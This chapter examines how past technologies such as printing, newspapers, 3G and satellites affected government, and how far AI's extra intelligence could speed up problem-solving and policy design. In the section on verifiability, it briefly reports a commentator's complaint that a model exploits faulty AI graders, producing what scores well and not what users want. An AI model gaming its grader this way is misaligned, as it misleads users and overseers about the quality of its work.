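The second route, through communication, has a longer history. Printing with movable type began in Mainz, Germany, around 1450, and by 1500 the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. In 1517 Martin Luther began attacking the Catholic Church's sale of indulgences, and printers spread his pamphlets across Germany faster than the authorities could suppress them.

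Presses might have gone to cities that were already open to new ideas. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2014) addressed this problem by using each city's distance from Mainz. Printing spread outwards from Mainz, so nearby cities tended to get a press earlier for reasons that had little to do with their religious leanings. Rubin estimated that having a press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. The estimate depends on distance from Mainz having no other connection with a city's religion, which is plausible but hard to prove.

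A long period of conflict followed. The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 let each German prince choose the religion of his territory, but it did not last. The Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618, killed about 8 million people, according to the World History Encyclopedia. *The Thirty Years' War as a European Media Event* describes how people used printed pamphlets to argue over the causes of the war and which alliances to make, and how regular news reports shaded into propaganda.

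Printing alone does not explain these wars. A textbook chapter, *Religious Wars*, notes that some part of Europe was at war 90 per cent of the time between 1500 and 1700, but it also describes an economic crisis that historians partly attribute to a worsening climate. Europeans had also fought long wars before printing. In the last phase of the Thirty Years' War, Catholic France fought the Catholic Habsburgs, so religion was not the only motive either.

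Printing brought large benefits in the same period. Cities that had a press before 1500 grew 60 per cent faster over the next century than similar cities without one, and the Reformation led Protestant printing cities to open more schools that taught in German. But governments took far longer to tolerate printed disagreement. England, for example, required printers to submit books to a censor until 1695, almost 250 years after the first press.

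### Newspapers and legislators

Local newspapers in the United States offer a clearer case of communication improving government. Snyder and Strömberg's *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2010) examines whether members of Congress work harder when the local paper writes about them. Simply comparing members who get more coverage with those who get less would mislead, since a hard-working member gives reporters more to write about.

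"Press Coverage and Political Accountability" (Snyder and Strömberg, 2010) used the fact that newspaper markets and congressional districts have different boundaries. Editors have more reason to cover a member of Congress when most of their readers live in that member's district than when their readers are spread over ten districts. Where the boundaries happened to match badly, the press covered the local member less, and voters were less likely to remember the member's name. These members also testified less often at congressional hearings, and their districts received less federal money.

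In *Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures*, Myers (2025) applied the same idea to 98 state legislative chambers between 2000 and 2022. He measured how well a district fits its newspapers by multiplying each paper's share of local sales by the share of its readers who live in the district, then adding up the results. In one rural Wisconsin district, the main paper has 63 per cent of sales, and 53 per cent of its readers live there, which gives 0.33. In the district next door, the main paper has 64 per cent of sales but comes from across the border in Minnesota, and only 6 per cent of its readers live in the district, which gives 0.04.

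Myers checked the method against nearly a million newspaper articles and confirmed that better-matched districts got more coverage of their legislators. Those legislators sponsored more bills, missed fewer votes and stayed closer to the views of the typical voter in their district. Voters there knew more about their own legislator but no more about politics in general, which suggests that the newspapers produced the effect, rather than differences in education or interest. Coverage also made it easier for sitting legislators to win re-election, perhaps because voters rewarded good work or perhaps just because the legislators were familiar.

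Of the evidence on communication, these two studies come closest to measuring what governments do rather than what people think of them. But they measure the effect of journalism, which needs reporters as well as printing presses. The internet has since weakened journalism by taking away most of the advertising that paid those reporters, and more than a third of American newspapers have closed since 2005.

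### Mobile internet and trust

Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, studied the effects of mobile internet access. Third-generation (3G) networks, the first to let people browse the web freely and share video from a phone, reached different regions in different years. The researchers combined coverage maps with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 to compare each region before and after 3G arrived.

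In an average region, 39 per cent of the population gained access over the decade. This lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 per cent, and raised the share of people who thought the government corrupt by 1.4 points, from 77 per cent. Confidence did not start to fall until the network arrived. It would have fallen earlier if phone companies had been expanding into places that were already discontented. An analysis based on lightning, which damages equipment and slows the building of networks but has no obvious connection with politics, gave similar results.

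Trust can fall because people have been misled or because they have learned something, and several of the findings suggest that people learned something. Confidence in the government fell only where the government did not censor the internet, and it fell most where the government controlled newspapers and television. Real corruption scandals affected opinion more in regions with 3G. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, confidence rose. Opinions of the local police, whom people can observe for themselves, did not change.

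Voters' response to the information is less encouraging. Guriev and colleagues also examined 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies. In an average region, the growth of 3G over the decade reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points, while right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6. Other opposition parties gained nothing. If voters had merely learned that their government was corrupt, some should have turned to those parties, so information can't be the whole explanation. The researchers had no data to test how much false stories contributed.

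### What hundreds of studies found

Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2022) collected 496 articles on digital media and politics for *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*. Most reported only correlations. In 24, the researchers used an experiment or a method like the lightning comparison to identify cause and effect.

The causal and non-causal studies mostly agreed. People who used digital media more took part in politics more and usually knew more about it. They also trusted institutions less, and their societies tended to have more polarisation and more support for populists. The favourable results came more often from emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, and the unfavourable ones from Europe and the United States. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The evidence is piling up* reports that an independent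 team repeated the review with studies up to March 2024 and reached the same conclusions.

The review counted the direction of results, not their size, so it can't show whether the gain in participation outweighs the loss of trust. Some of the favourable findings may also be overstated. For outcomes such as participation and knowledge, 76 per cent of results from studies that did not share their data were favourable to democracy, compared with 58 per cent from studies that did. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues were also reluctant to call a fall in trust harmful everywhere, because although it may endanger an established democracy, it may also be the first step towards removing a dictator.

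### Counting missiles from space

Technology for detecting nuclear tests from a distance helped make one arms control agreement possible. In the 1950s and 1960s the United States would not sign a treaty limiting Soviet weapons unless it could check Soviet compliance, and Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies. The partial test ban of 1963, which Wiesner and York had welcomed as a first step, covered only tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect without inspectors. It left out underground tests largely because the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviets would allow no more than three.

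Satellites offered a way round the dispute. In August 1960 an American Corona satellite returned film that covered more Soviet territory than all previous U-2 spy plane flights combined. The Soviet Union at first denounced spying from space, but it dropped its objections after launching satellites of its own. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, their first agreements to limit long-range nuclear forces. Both countries froze their number of missile launchers and promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", which included satellites. They also promised not to hide launchers from these systems.

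The arms-race game shows why this helped. Suppose the two rivals play it every year, and each will start racing as soon as it catches the other doing so. A rival who races in secret gets 4 points a year instead of 3, and once caught gets 1 instead of 3. If the secret lasts ten years, the cheat gains 10 points and then loses 2 a year, so the gain takes fifteen years to disappear. If the secret lasts one year, the cheat is worse off by the end of the second. Satellites helped each superpower catch cheating early, as the fishers of Alanya could from a boat on the next site.

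SALT I limited missile launchers but not warheads, because satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile. Both countries then put several warheads on each missile, adding thousands to their arsenals over the next decade. A 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles needed inspectors on the ground. Inspection had been possible all along, but Mikhail Gorbachev was the first Soviet leader willing to accept it.

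Satellites could not make either side want a treaty. If one rival expects to win an unrestricted arms race, it has no reason to sign, however well satellites can check compliance. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002 because it wanted to build such defences, not because it had caught Russia cheating. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, even though satellites were far better than in 1972 and AI could help analysts search the images.

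### Ogburn's cultural lag

In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that tools and machines usually change first, and that laws and customs adapt later. He called the delay *cultural lag* and thought it caused many social problems.

One of his main examples was factory accidents. By about 1870 machines were injuring many American workers, but courts still used rules that suited small workshops. An injured worker generally had to prove that the employer was at fault, and often failed. Most states introduced automatic compensation only after 1910.

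Germany had passed an accident insurance law in 1884, although its factories used much the same machines. Its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, hoped to win workers away from the socialists. The length of the lag therefore depended heavily on politics. Institutions can also change first, as when patent laws encourage invention. Ogburn later accepted that the leading change need not be technological.

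The idea of a lag also assumes that people know how institutions should adapt. That is reasonable for injured workers, since hardly anyone now wants to go back to the old rules. It is much less clear for social media, where one government may ban a platform, another may leave it alone, and both may think they have adapted. Nobody can say which of them is behind without an agreed measure of good government.

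### Does technology magnify what is already there?

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who spent years on projects to bring computers to poor communities in India, argues in *Geek Heresy* (2015) that technology mainly amplifies the existing intentions and abilities of people and institutions. In his view, computers help a good school more than a bad one and can't make a bad school good.

Much of the evidence suggests that a technology's effects depend on local conditions and on how people use it. Mobile internet raised confidence in honest governments and lowered it in corrupt ones. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues describe a Russian study in which social media increased hate crimes only where nationalist feeling was already strong. In Europe, right-leaning digital media won votes for the far right mainly in the south, while high journalistic standards seem to have weakened the effect in the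 north. Radio has also had opposite effects within one country. Broadcasters in Rwanda used it to incite the massacre of the Tutsi minority in 1994, and a radio soap opera afterwards reduced prejudice between the country's ethnic groups in a year-long experiment.

But almost any outcome can look like amplification in hindsight, and some of the findings don't fit it well. Digital media lowered trust in many established democracies as well as in dictatorships, which looks more like the same effect on different systems. Satellites removed an obstacle that had helped to block agreement between the superpowers, when there was hardly any existing agreement to amplify.

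There is little historical reason to expect better technology to improve government by itself. The clearest gains came when the main obstacle was a lack of information, as when voters did not know what their legislator was doing or one superpower could not count the other's missiles. Even then, the information was useful only because voters could act on it in an election and both superpowers already wanted a limit on missiles.

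## How far does extra intelligence speed up different kinds of problem?

Satellites and local newspapers improved government by supplying information people lacked. AI can do that too, but it also does some of the thinking, so earlier technologies are only a partial guide to its effects. How much the extra thinking helps depends on what else a task needs. A mathematician looking for a proof needs little besides ideas and time, while a minister reforming schools also needs money, years of results and teachers who will cooperate.

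### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested comparing problems by asking "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" He was applying the economic idea of marginal return, which is the extra output from one more unit of an input, such as labour, when everything else stays the same. An air force with idle planes gains from hiring pilots, but once every plane has a pilot, another one adds nothing.

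Amodei had in mind millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Today's models fit part of that description, since they prove previously unproved theorems and work in large teams. He rejected both the idea that such a system would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He listed five factors that would limit it. The government examples below are not his.

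| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | An example from government |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed of the outside world** | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | A new curriculum takes years to show results |
| **Need for data** | Physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them | A country has only one constitution to learn from |
| **Intrinsic complexity** | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Nobody can tell which protest will become a revolution |
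| **Human constraints** | Regulation and misplaced fears held back nuclear power | Voters reject a reform |
| **Physical laws** | Computation needs a minimum amount of energy | Seldom the main obstacle |

Some problems are intrinsically complex. In a chaotic system, for example, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends useful forecasts by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

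Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology, and guesses that AI could speed up major discoveries there at least tenfold. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. (Repeated success may also come from the money and good students that earlier success brings.) Many discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He stops short of predicting a hundredfold speed-up because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

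He is less worried about clinical trials than one might expect. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and measuring a tiny benefit takes a huge study. The Covid mRNA vaccines worked very well and won approval in nine months. The same reasoning applies to schools, where a trial that needs 8,700 pupils to detect an average-sized improvement would need only about 87 to detect one ten times as large. So if an AI invented a much better way of teaching, it would also be much easier to test, though nobody knows whether such a method exists.

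### Why Amodei expects less in politics

Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour peace and democracy in the way he expects it to favour health, mainly because human conflict is adversarial and AI can help both sides. A tumour may evolve resistance to a drug, but no opposing researchers are working to defeat the treatment. He also expects better propaganda and surveillance to be especially useful to autocrats.

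A simple model shows how the benefits of extra intelligence can cancel out in a contest. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and each puts in 10 units, so the chances are even. If AI multiplies one side's effort by 100, that side's chance rises to 99 per cent. If both sides get the AI, each puts in the equivalent of 1,000 units and the chances are even again. Extra intelligence is therefore extremely valuable to each side individually, even though the two gain nothing overall when both have it. Election campaigns, arms races and lawsuits are partly like this, although better arguments on both sides of a lawsuit may also help the judge reach the right decision.

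Amodei concludes that people will have to fight for a good outcome. He wants a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from its adversaries, and then to offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. A rival that expects this strategy has a reason to develop AI faster.

Within countries, he hopes that better health and education will increase support for democracy, and that AI that dictators can't censor will help dissidents organise. The historical evidence for the first hope is weak. Acemoglu and colleagues found little sign that countries become more democratic as they grow richer, though they studied income, not health or schooling.

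Amodei's ideas for improving existing democracies are more modest. Courts have to interpret phrases such as "cruel and unusual punishment", which nobody could turn into ordinary software. AI can apply such vague standards in a repeatable way, so Amodei thinks it could help judges be more consistent. It could also help people claim everything the law entitles them to. He calls these ideas somewhat vague and is much less confident about them than about medicine. Helping with claims looks the most promising because, unlike deciding who ought to qualify for a benefit, it is close to a technical problem. The law already sets out who should get the benefit, and an official can check whether a claimant qualifies.

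### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

The economist Tyler Cowen agreed with much of Dario Amodei's essay but expected slower progress. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, he wrote that he saw human imperfections and current institutional and legal constraints as "more binding" than Amodei did. His reply was two sentences long and gave no figures.

A 100-week project might consist of 95 weeks of thinking and 5 weeks of waiting for things such as deliveries and signatures. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the 95 weeks shrink to 0.95 and the whole project takes 5.95 weeks, which is about 17 times faster. If only 20 of the 100 weeks were thinking, they would shrink to 0.2, but the other 80 would remain, so the project would be only about 1.25 times faster.

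| Share of the time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **95%** | 6.9 times faster | 16.8 times faster | 20 times faster |
| **50%** | 1.8 times faster | 1.98 times faster | 2 times faster |
| **20%** | 1.22 times faster | 1.25 times faster | 1.25 times faster |

If thinking takes up a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors to a computer. In the bottom row, nearly all the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed. If changing a law is like that, a brilliant adviser would get it done hardly any sooner than a very good one.

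### Intelligence saturation

Amdahl's law assumes that thinking can't replace any of the waiting. Economists use a more flexible formula for combining two inputs:

Y = (aA^r + (1 − a)H^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is output, A is the amount of AI thinking, and H is everything else, such as experiments, machines and human decisions. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on thinking. The number r measures how easily one input can replace the other. At r = 1 the inputs are perfect substitutes, and output is their weighted sum. When r is below 0 they are complements, like planes and pilots, and a shortage of one limits the use of the other.

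With r = −1 and a = 1/2, the formula simplifies to Y = 2AH/(A + H). Since A/(A + H) is always less than 1, output stays below 2H however large A becomes, and only increasing H raises that limit. This is Amdahl's law for a project that is half thinking. With H fixed at 1, raising A from 1 to 100 raises output from 1 to 1.98, as in the middle row of the table.

The ceiling is very sensitive to r, as these results for a = 1/2 and H = 1 show.

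| | A = 1 | A = 10 | A = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **r = −1** | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| **r = −0.25** | 1 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| **r = 0.5** | 1 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply a formula of this kind to the whole economy. They separate intelligence tasks, which people can do remotely, from physical tasks, which need a body or a machine on site. Dinner needs both a recipe and a cook, and Kording and Marinescu know of no recipe that would dramatically increase people's enjoyment of food. In schools, AI could write better materials, but somebody still has to run the classroom, and American districts that taught online during the pandemic had significantly worse results. If the physical side stays fixed, each addition of intelligence brings a smaller gain than the last, and the gains eventually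 shrink almost to nothing, which they call saturation.

In one simulation, the stock of AI doubles every six months. Wages rise while AI takes over the intelligence tasks, then level off some time after it has replaced every worker in them. If intelligence and physical work are instead assumed to be easy to substitute for each other, output and wages can keep growing without limit once automation is complete. Much of the disagreement between economists who expect modest effects and AI experts who expect explosive growth may come down to how easily they assume one can substitute for the other.

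Nobody has measured that number for advanced AI. Kording and Marinescu take their value from research on workers and machines in manufacturing, so the saturation in their main results follows from an assumption. Their supporting evidence is about people. For example, cognitive ability falls slightly as pay rises among the highest earners, and each researcher has contributed less to economic growth as the number of researchers has grown. We may not learn much about millions of fast copies of a machine from differences among people.

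In government, the scarce input is often agreement rather than anything physical. For example, a treaty needs ratification and a tax needs votes. A state could certainly make decisions faster by letting an AI decide without asking anyone, but most people would not regard that as a better way of doing the same job.

### Why checkable problems come first

Intelligence is also easier to produce for some tasks than for others. The main reason is *verifiability*, which means how quickly, cheaply and reliably people or programs can check a proposed answer. An extreme case is the *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, which the research group Epoch AI chose so that a program can check any proposed solution. One problem is to find a grid of plus and minus signs, with 668 rows and 668 columns, in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. Finding such a grid is very hard, but a computer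 can check one almost instantly. Another problem concerns committee elections, and whether some group of voters could always do better by using its fair share of the seats. So a program can check answers even to a question about representation, once somebody has defined what is fair.

Verifiability helps in training because a model can attempt huge numbers of problems while a program scores each attempt. Training then strengthens whatever led to high scores, a method known as reinforcement learning. Verifiability also helps when the model is looking for an answer. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt. In 500 independent attempts, it has a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one right. A perfect checker will find the right one. Without a checker, somebody has to pick an answer blindly, and it still has only a 1 per cent chance of being right.

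An unreliable checker is not much better. If it passes every right answer but also 10 per cent of the wrong ones, about 5 right answers and 50 wrong ones will pass, so someone who trusts the checker will be wrong ten times out of eleven. Making more attempts doesn't help, because the wrong answers that pass increase in proportion to the right ones.

A model can also learn to exploit a faulty checker. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will score highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Social programmes have the same weakness when officials judge them by something easy to count. For example, a school that trains pupils for one test can raise its scores without teaching them much else.

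Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, analyse what happens when AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with that research, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could improve rapidly on tasks that are easy to check, including much of mathematics and coding, while broad ones lag behind. They think old mathematical puzzles might then be solved and new materials discovered "alongside sluggish progress in less self-contained or messier domains". Narrow progress could also improve broad capabilities, for instance if a narrow system discovered how to learn from far fewer examples.

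Even AI research may advance in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model whose training requires two processes, only one of which AI can improve. As that process becomes very efficient, the other accounts for nearly all the cost and the spurt ends, by the same arithmetic as with r = −1.

Nelson gave a similar explanation for why medicine improved faster than schooling, though he was writing about human researchers. If it also holds for machines, AI will speed up the fields that already progress quickly, and the gap between technical and social know-how will widen before it narrows.

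### Theorems and research judgement

In 2026 mathematics sped up as this account would predict. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859.

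OpenAI's results from October show what a model can achieve when answers are easy to check. The company had given a model about 4,000 open mathematical problems, and it published results on 372, most of them full solutions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. The model failed on nine problems in ten, but OpenAI lost only computing time on those. No country can try 4,000 school reforms and keep the 372 that work. Mistakes also came to light quickly. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, whereas the Royal Navy took years to find out that its limes did not prevent scurvy.

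The number of solved problems doesn't measure how much anyone benefits. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but had no doubt that some uses would follow once people understood the ideas. Reaching that understanding is slow and depends on human readers, unless they leave it to AI as well.

Results from tests of research judgement are more mixed. In *TASTE* (2026), Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Even 60 per cent may overstate the model's ability, because random guessing would score that high or higher about once in 25 tries. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in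 November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, but the experts could be wrong. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) instead judges models by their results on eight AI research tasks. The model decides what experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI writes the code. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip. The standard for each task is the best human attempt, drawn from 24 experts recruited to work under the same limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reached comparable scores with less than half the computing time (it was 2.3 times as efficient, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost.

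The efficiency of the leading models on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every 15 months. So models have recently improved faster at using fewer experiments than at reaching results that people could not.

Models in Jaffe and Sherburn's test saw a score after each experiment and could change course, while TASTE gave them one choice and no feedback. That difference probably explains some of the gap, though the two tests also differ in subject and format. The gap therefore does not show that AI is good at calculation and bad at judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn say they deliberately chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to verify. A minister choosing between two school reforms faces a choice more like those in TASTE.

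Other evidence also suggests that solving problems and exercising judgement are partly separate skills. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) compares 11 models on a coding test and on a test of choosing between two ways to continue a long task. DeepSeek V4 Flash came fifth in coding and tenth in choosing, while GPT-5.5 came eighth in coding and second in choosing. With so few models, the true link between the two skills could be anything from almost none to very strong. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two lead its index of AI capabilities.

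### Working around the bottleneck

Bottleneck calculations assume that the slow part of a project stays fixed, which may be reasonable over one year but not over twenty. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around limits other than physical laws over time. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or build a bigger particle accelerator to get the data they lack. Malaria currently needs treatment each time a person catches it. A one-time vaccine would be far easier to distribute, and altering the mosquitoes might remove the need to reach every patient. Both would be technological fixes in Weinberg's sense, since they would require persuading fewer people.

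Removing part of a bottleneck helps most once thinking is fast. In the project that was 95 per cent thinking, waiting takes up 5 of the remaining 5.95 weeks. Halving the wait cuts the total to 3.45 weeks, making the project 29 times faster than at the start instead of 17. In the project that was 20 per cent thinking, halving the 80 weeks of other work doubles the overall speed, from 1.25 to 2.5 times the original. The models in Jaffe and Sherburn's test were already doing something like this when they reached a given score with fewer hours of experiments.

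Bottlenecks in AI research matter especially because, if AI can remove them, progress there would feed on itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would happen if each one-point rise on Epoch's capabilities index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which Claude models gained 16 points. That is about 9 per cent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers were probably exaggerating. But they also think the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

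Past forecasts have mostly underrated AI, which is another reason not to be too confident about limits. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. djbinder recalls that only a few years ago people were mocking such models because they couldn't reliably multiply.

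However, those forecasts were about what AI could do on a test with an answer key. They underestimated A, and their failure is much weaker evidence about H. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. That may change quickly as models improve and firms reorganise, but it shows that A can rise a lot before output responds.

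Working around people can also cause further delay. If an official finds a way to avoid consulting the public, people may object strongly and slow things down, whereas nobody minds if a researcher replaces a five-year study with a better one that takes a month. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A clever engineer might win over some of the neighbours with a quieter building that uses less water, but others don't want the AI, however good the building is.

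## Could AI learn enough about a society to design its policies?

To design a housing policy, a model needs facts about the people the policy would affect, and many of those facts aren't written down. Economists have argued since the 1920s about whether a central authority could gather such facts, at first as part of a dispute over whether a socialist government could run an economy without markets.

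### Hayek and Lange on planning

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no single mind ever has all the relevant information about an economy, though he accepted that if one did, finding the best use of the economy's resources would be a matter of pure logic. A shipper, for example, earns a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle this week. Statistics can't convey this knowledge to a planning board, because statisticians produce totals by combining things that differ in place and quality.

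Prices let people use one another's knowledge without collecting it. If a source of tin runs out, the price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less tin without needing to know why.

In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), the Polish economist Oskar Lange recalled a different argument, made by Hayek and Lionel Robbins, that a planner would need to solve thousands of equations at once, which they considered impossible in practice. He had replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price whenever demand exceeded supply. By 1967 he thought a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and he called the market "a computing device of the preelectronic age".

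Lange was right that a computer could do the calculations, at least in a simple case. Suppose an economy makes a million products, each with 100 others as direct inputs. A planner can start with what consumers want, add the inputs for making it, then the inputs for making those, and so on. Each round takes about 100 million multiplications. Later rounds add less and less, so 50 rounds, or 5 billion multiplications, might be enough. A laptop can do that in a few seconds. Choosing among several ways of making each product takes much more computing, but computers keep improving.

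However, the planner first needs those 100 million numbers, and they have to be correct for the current week. Factory managers may also have reasons to misreport them. If a manager's production target depends on the capacity she declares, she will want to declare less than she has. The same problem of private information sometimes prevents a buyer and a seller from agreeing on a sale that would benefit both.

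In a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), Hayek added that competition reveals facts that nobody would otherwise know. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of the Walkman. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979. People wanted a Walkman partly because they had seen one, so in 1978 that demand didn't yet exist for a planner to measure.

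Faster computers therefore address only the objection about equations. They don't supply facts that are hard to report or that people learn only when somebody takes a risk.

### Does AI change the argument?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI can also help with facts that are hard to report, because it turns local know-how into data that a head office can use. Their early example is Mrs. Fields Cookies, a chain that used a central computer system in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Its co-founder described the manager's job as carrying out the plan rather than making it.

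Their model compares two ways of owning a pair of cafés. A manager who owns her ovens has more reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, because she could still profit from that knowledge if she fell out with head office. But a head office that owns both cafés can coordinate them, which makes each manager's effort more valuable. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and let α be the share of the original value that a manager could get without head office. Central ownership is certain to produce more if λ > 1 + 3α. For example, if a manager could get a fifth of the original value by herself, central ownership is certain to produce more if coordination raises the value of extra effort by more than 60 per cent.

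That condition applies only if head office can obtain the manager's knowledge. If it can't, local ownership always produces more in the model, as Hayek would have expected. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is making it possible for head office to obtain more and more knowledge. They accept that people still do better with rare cases and unusual tastes, though they expect this advantage to shrink.

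Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, replies that prediction isn't discovery and that simulated prices differ from prices people pay with their own money. He expects AI to improve planning inside firms and governments, but only while a competitive market surrounds them. Some AI developers agree. The blogger DBx (2026) quotes a July 2026 statement in which the company Thinking Machines cited Hayek and said central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence".

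The cookie chain fits Zou's view rather well. It could buy flour at a market price and learn from its profits whether the plan was working. A ministry of education has no profits to check, and parents can't easily go elsewhere.

If a government collects better data, the officials it monitors may also get better at hiding information. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute describes how China's central government judged provincial officials by figures such as economic growth, which led them to manipulate the figures. If the central government starts using language models to assess those officials, they can slant the documents that the models read.

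### Predicting one child's life

Hayek's argument leaves open how much a model could learn from the data that governments and researchers do have. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a competition called the Fragile Families Challenge. The data came from a study that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000, and included 12,942 pieces of information on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. Teams saw the outcomes for half the families and had to predict them for the rest.

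The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams and scored them on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss. The scale uses squared errors, so a score of 0.19 means that the typical error was only 10 per cent smaller than from guessing the average. A simple model with four variables chosen by an expert did nearly as well as the winners.

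Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. The best model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 for a boy they call Charles, but he reported 1.75. He was attending an online school, and that term he had moved to the basement, where he played video games. His mother stopped this and his grades recovered. No information collected by the age of nine could have revealed this episode. Other causes could have been measured but were not, such as an elderly neighbour who got one girl ready for school every morning. Adding more variables would catch some of these, but each extra variable makes it harder to learn reliable patterns from a few thousand families.

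In October 2026, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues extended the test to 484 outcomes in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, training up to 15,160 models for each. Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but most were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable outcomes, the complex models did little better than a very simple method. The study used standard statistical learning methods and data on at most a few thousand families, so its results don't establish a limit on what newer AI could do.

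Other data give better results. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 Germans, written as sequences of events. It correctly predicted both the next event in a person's life and the age at which it happened 35 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the best conventional method. Most of the gain was in timing, since the conventional method predicted the right event 58 per cent of the time, against the model's 62 per cent. The task is also easier than the Challenge, because some events follow others almost automatically, as the end of military service follows its start.

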